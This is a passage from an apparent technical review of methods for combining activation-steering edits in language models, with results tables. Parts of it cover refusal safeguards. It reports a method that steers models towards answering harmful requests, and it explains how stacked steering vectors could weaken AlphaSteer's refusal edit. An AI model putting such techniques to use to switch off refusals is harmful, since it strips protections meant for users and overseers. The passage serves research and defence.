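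The directions had low cosine similarity from the start, so the improvement can't come mainly from removing overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made both gates act strongly at the same time more often, and it reduced how often their strengths had the same sign from 71% to 39% of cases. A negative strength pushes the activation away from an attribute's direction, so training can make a gate counteract its own edit at some tokens and layers.

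Every combination requires a new round of training, and 20 attributes give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Every combination that Gurgurov and colleagues tested included a language, and their triples added one style and one safety-related behaviour. The study covered truthfulness, bias and refusal, but never tested them together.

### Training the combination itself

Steering tokens avoid retraining for each combination by learning how to combine behaviours in general. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, leave the model's weights and activations alone and add trained vectors to the end of the prompt, where the model processes them like words. Training has two stages:

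1. For each behaviour, train a vector so that the model's next-token probabilities match those it gives when it reads a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish".
2. Freeze those vectors and train one more, a composition token that goes between them, so that the model behaves as if it had read both instructions.

The 15 behaviours cover language, length, formatting and number of sentences, all of which a program can check. The composition token's training included 11 of them, and the other four appeared only in tests. The table shows the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that met every requirement.

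| Method | Familiar pairs | Pairs with a new behaviour | Triples with a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| With the composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Composition token and instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The composition token was trained only on pairs, so its success with triples suggests that it learned something general about combining behaviours. In Qwen3 14B, adding triples to the training data lowered accuracy on the hardest triples from 68.0% to 63.9%. Tokens did not beat instructions in every model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens and instructions were about equal on triples with a new behaviour, at 39.5% and 40.2%, but using both raised accuracy to 52.9%.

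Results still depended on the order of the tokens. For combinations of three behaviours in Qwen3 8B, the best and worst orders differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour in the 14B model, results with tokens alone became unstable across orders, though adding instructions helped.

In the same study, ordinary steering vectors met both requirements in under 2% of pairs. This may not reflect interference, because adding a constant vector is a poor way to get an exact word count even when length is the only behaviour being steered. Steering tokens worked for length and format, but this doesn't show that they would combine truthfulness with refusal.

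K-Steering, which Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one nonlinear classifier to recognise all the attributes. At each step it moves the activation along the classifier's gradient, the direction that most quickly raises the scores for the desired attributes. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this direction depends on the current activation.

Nonlinearity alone does not make a single step account for interactions. If the method maximises f₁(h) + f₂(h), where f₁ and f₂ are the scores for two attributes, the gradient is

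∇f₁(h) + ∇f₂(h)

so one step is the same as adding two separate vectors computed at h. Interactions matter only if the method takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each. When Gurgurov and colleagues ran K-Steering on their pairs, it scored 43.2, below constant addition at 49.6. They tried many settings, but the result still comes from the developers of a competing method.

### Protecting harmless prompts

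Some methods try to confine an edit to the prompts that need it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do this for refusal by making the edit vanish on harmless requests. They collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component, called the null space. A projection P keeps only those components. They then fit a matrix D so that DPh is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts, and edit each activation as

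h′ = h + λDPh

Suppose harmless activations always have a third coordinate of 0 and harmful ones have a third coordinate of 1. P keeps only that coordinate, and D turns it into the refusal vector. Harmless prompts then receive no edit, while harmful prompts receive the full vector.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. The first column is the average over seven kinds of attack, and the second is the average over four tests of helpfulness, mathematics and false refusals.

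| Version | Attacks blocked | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48%, 21%, 25% | 67.1, 77.6, 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100%, 100%, 99% | 29.1, 19.7, 2.4 |
| With the null-space constraint | 92%, 97%, 98% | 67.3, 75.9, 62.4 |

The constraint preserved nearly all of the models' usefulness with little loss of protection. A simpler gate may do even better. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the steering strength with one number per token, and it balanced usefulness and protection better than AlphaSteer on all three models tested, especially Qwen2.5 7B.

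Sheng and colleagues tested only one edit, and stacking could break the guarantee. If another edit adds v first, the refusal edit computes

DP(h + v) = DPh + DPv

The last term is the same for every prompt, so unless Pv is zero, a steering vector for tone or format could switch on part of the refusal edit for harmless requests or weaken it for harmful ones. Including harmless activations with v added when computing P should prevent the first problem, but P would then have to be refitted whenever the other edits change.

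### Minimising collateral damage

Nguyen and colleagues also built a steering method that tries to minimize their measure of collateral damage, which gives more weight to directions in which activations are typically large. The method keeps the activation's length fixed and takes a specified cosine between the activation and the target direction. Many activations satisfy both conditions, so the method searches for the one that causes the least damage. It starts by rotating the original activation straight towards the target, then improves the result step by step while still satisfying both conditions.

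In tests that steered four models towards answering harmful requests, the method preserved up to 20 points more accuracy than addition at the same attack success rate. But it performed about the same as the simple rotation. Averaged over strengths, its attack success rate was between 0.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher, and its accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotating the activation instead of adding a vector to it. The method slowed text generation by 0.9–4.0%.

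This approach could also protect an earlier edit, because users can choose which directions deserve extra weight. Ignore the fixed length for simplicity, and suppose that all directions have weight 1 except the first edit's direction u, which has an extra weight k. The least damaging way to raise the readout along v is then to move along

v − [k/(1 + k)]cu

This has the same form as the vector from sequential training, with k in place of s². The next table shows the trade-off when c = 0.87 and the edit raises the readout along v by 1.

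| Extra weight k | Unwanted change along u | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.77 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.03 |

Halving the cross-talk makes the shift about a third longer, while eliminating it doubles the shift's length. A moderate weight may therefore be better than full orthogonality when strong edits already threaten fluency. Nguyen and colleagues tested only single edits, so nobody knows yet how well this would work in a stack.

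### Requirements and costs

The final table lists the test of composing that each method mainly addresses and the largest number of edits researchers applied together. The costs were measured on different models and tasks, so they are not a basis for ranking the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Test of composing | Edits together | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt | The vectors and an order of priority | First edit holds | 2 | Not measured separately; half the second vector's length at c = 0.87, by calculation |
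| Symmetric orthogonalisation | All the vectors | No other behaviour changes | 1, from a set of 5 | 6–17% of the original signal; less fluent text in Llama |
| Orthogonal setting | The vectors and the average activations for each trait | Order; first edit holds | 2 | Lower peak effect than addition for coordination; fluency not measured |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | About 10,000 labelled examples per trait, and training in sequence | First edit holds | 3 | 46% higher perplexity |
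| Jointly trained gates | Example answers and training for each combination | First edit holds | 3 | 6.8 points of knowledge accuracy for pairs, 9.5 for triples |
| Steering tokens | About 50,000 example answers per behaviour, and two stages of training | Order | 4 | Results still depend on order; no loss of reply quality compared with instructions |
| K-Steering | A trained nonlinear classifier | First edit holds | 2 | Scored 6.4 points below constant addition in a rerun |
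| Null-space constraint | Activations from harmless and harmful prompts | No other behaviour changes | 1 | At most 1.7 points of usefulness |
| Collateral-damage minimisation | Activations from ordinary text | No other behaviour changes | 1 | 0.9–4.0% slower generation |
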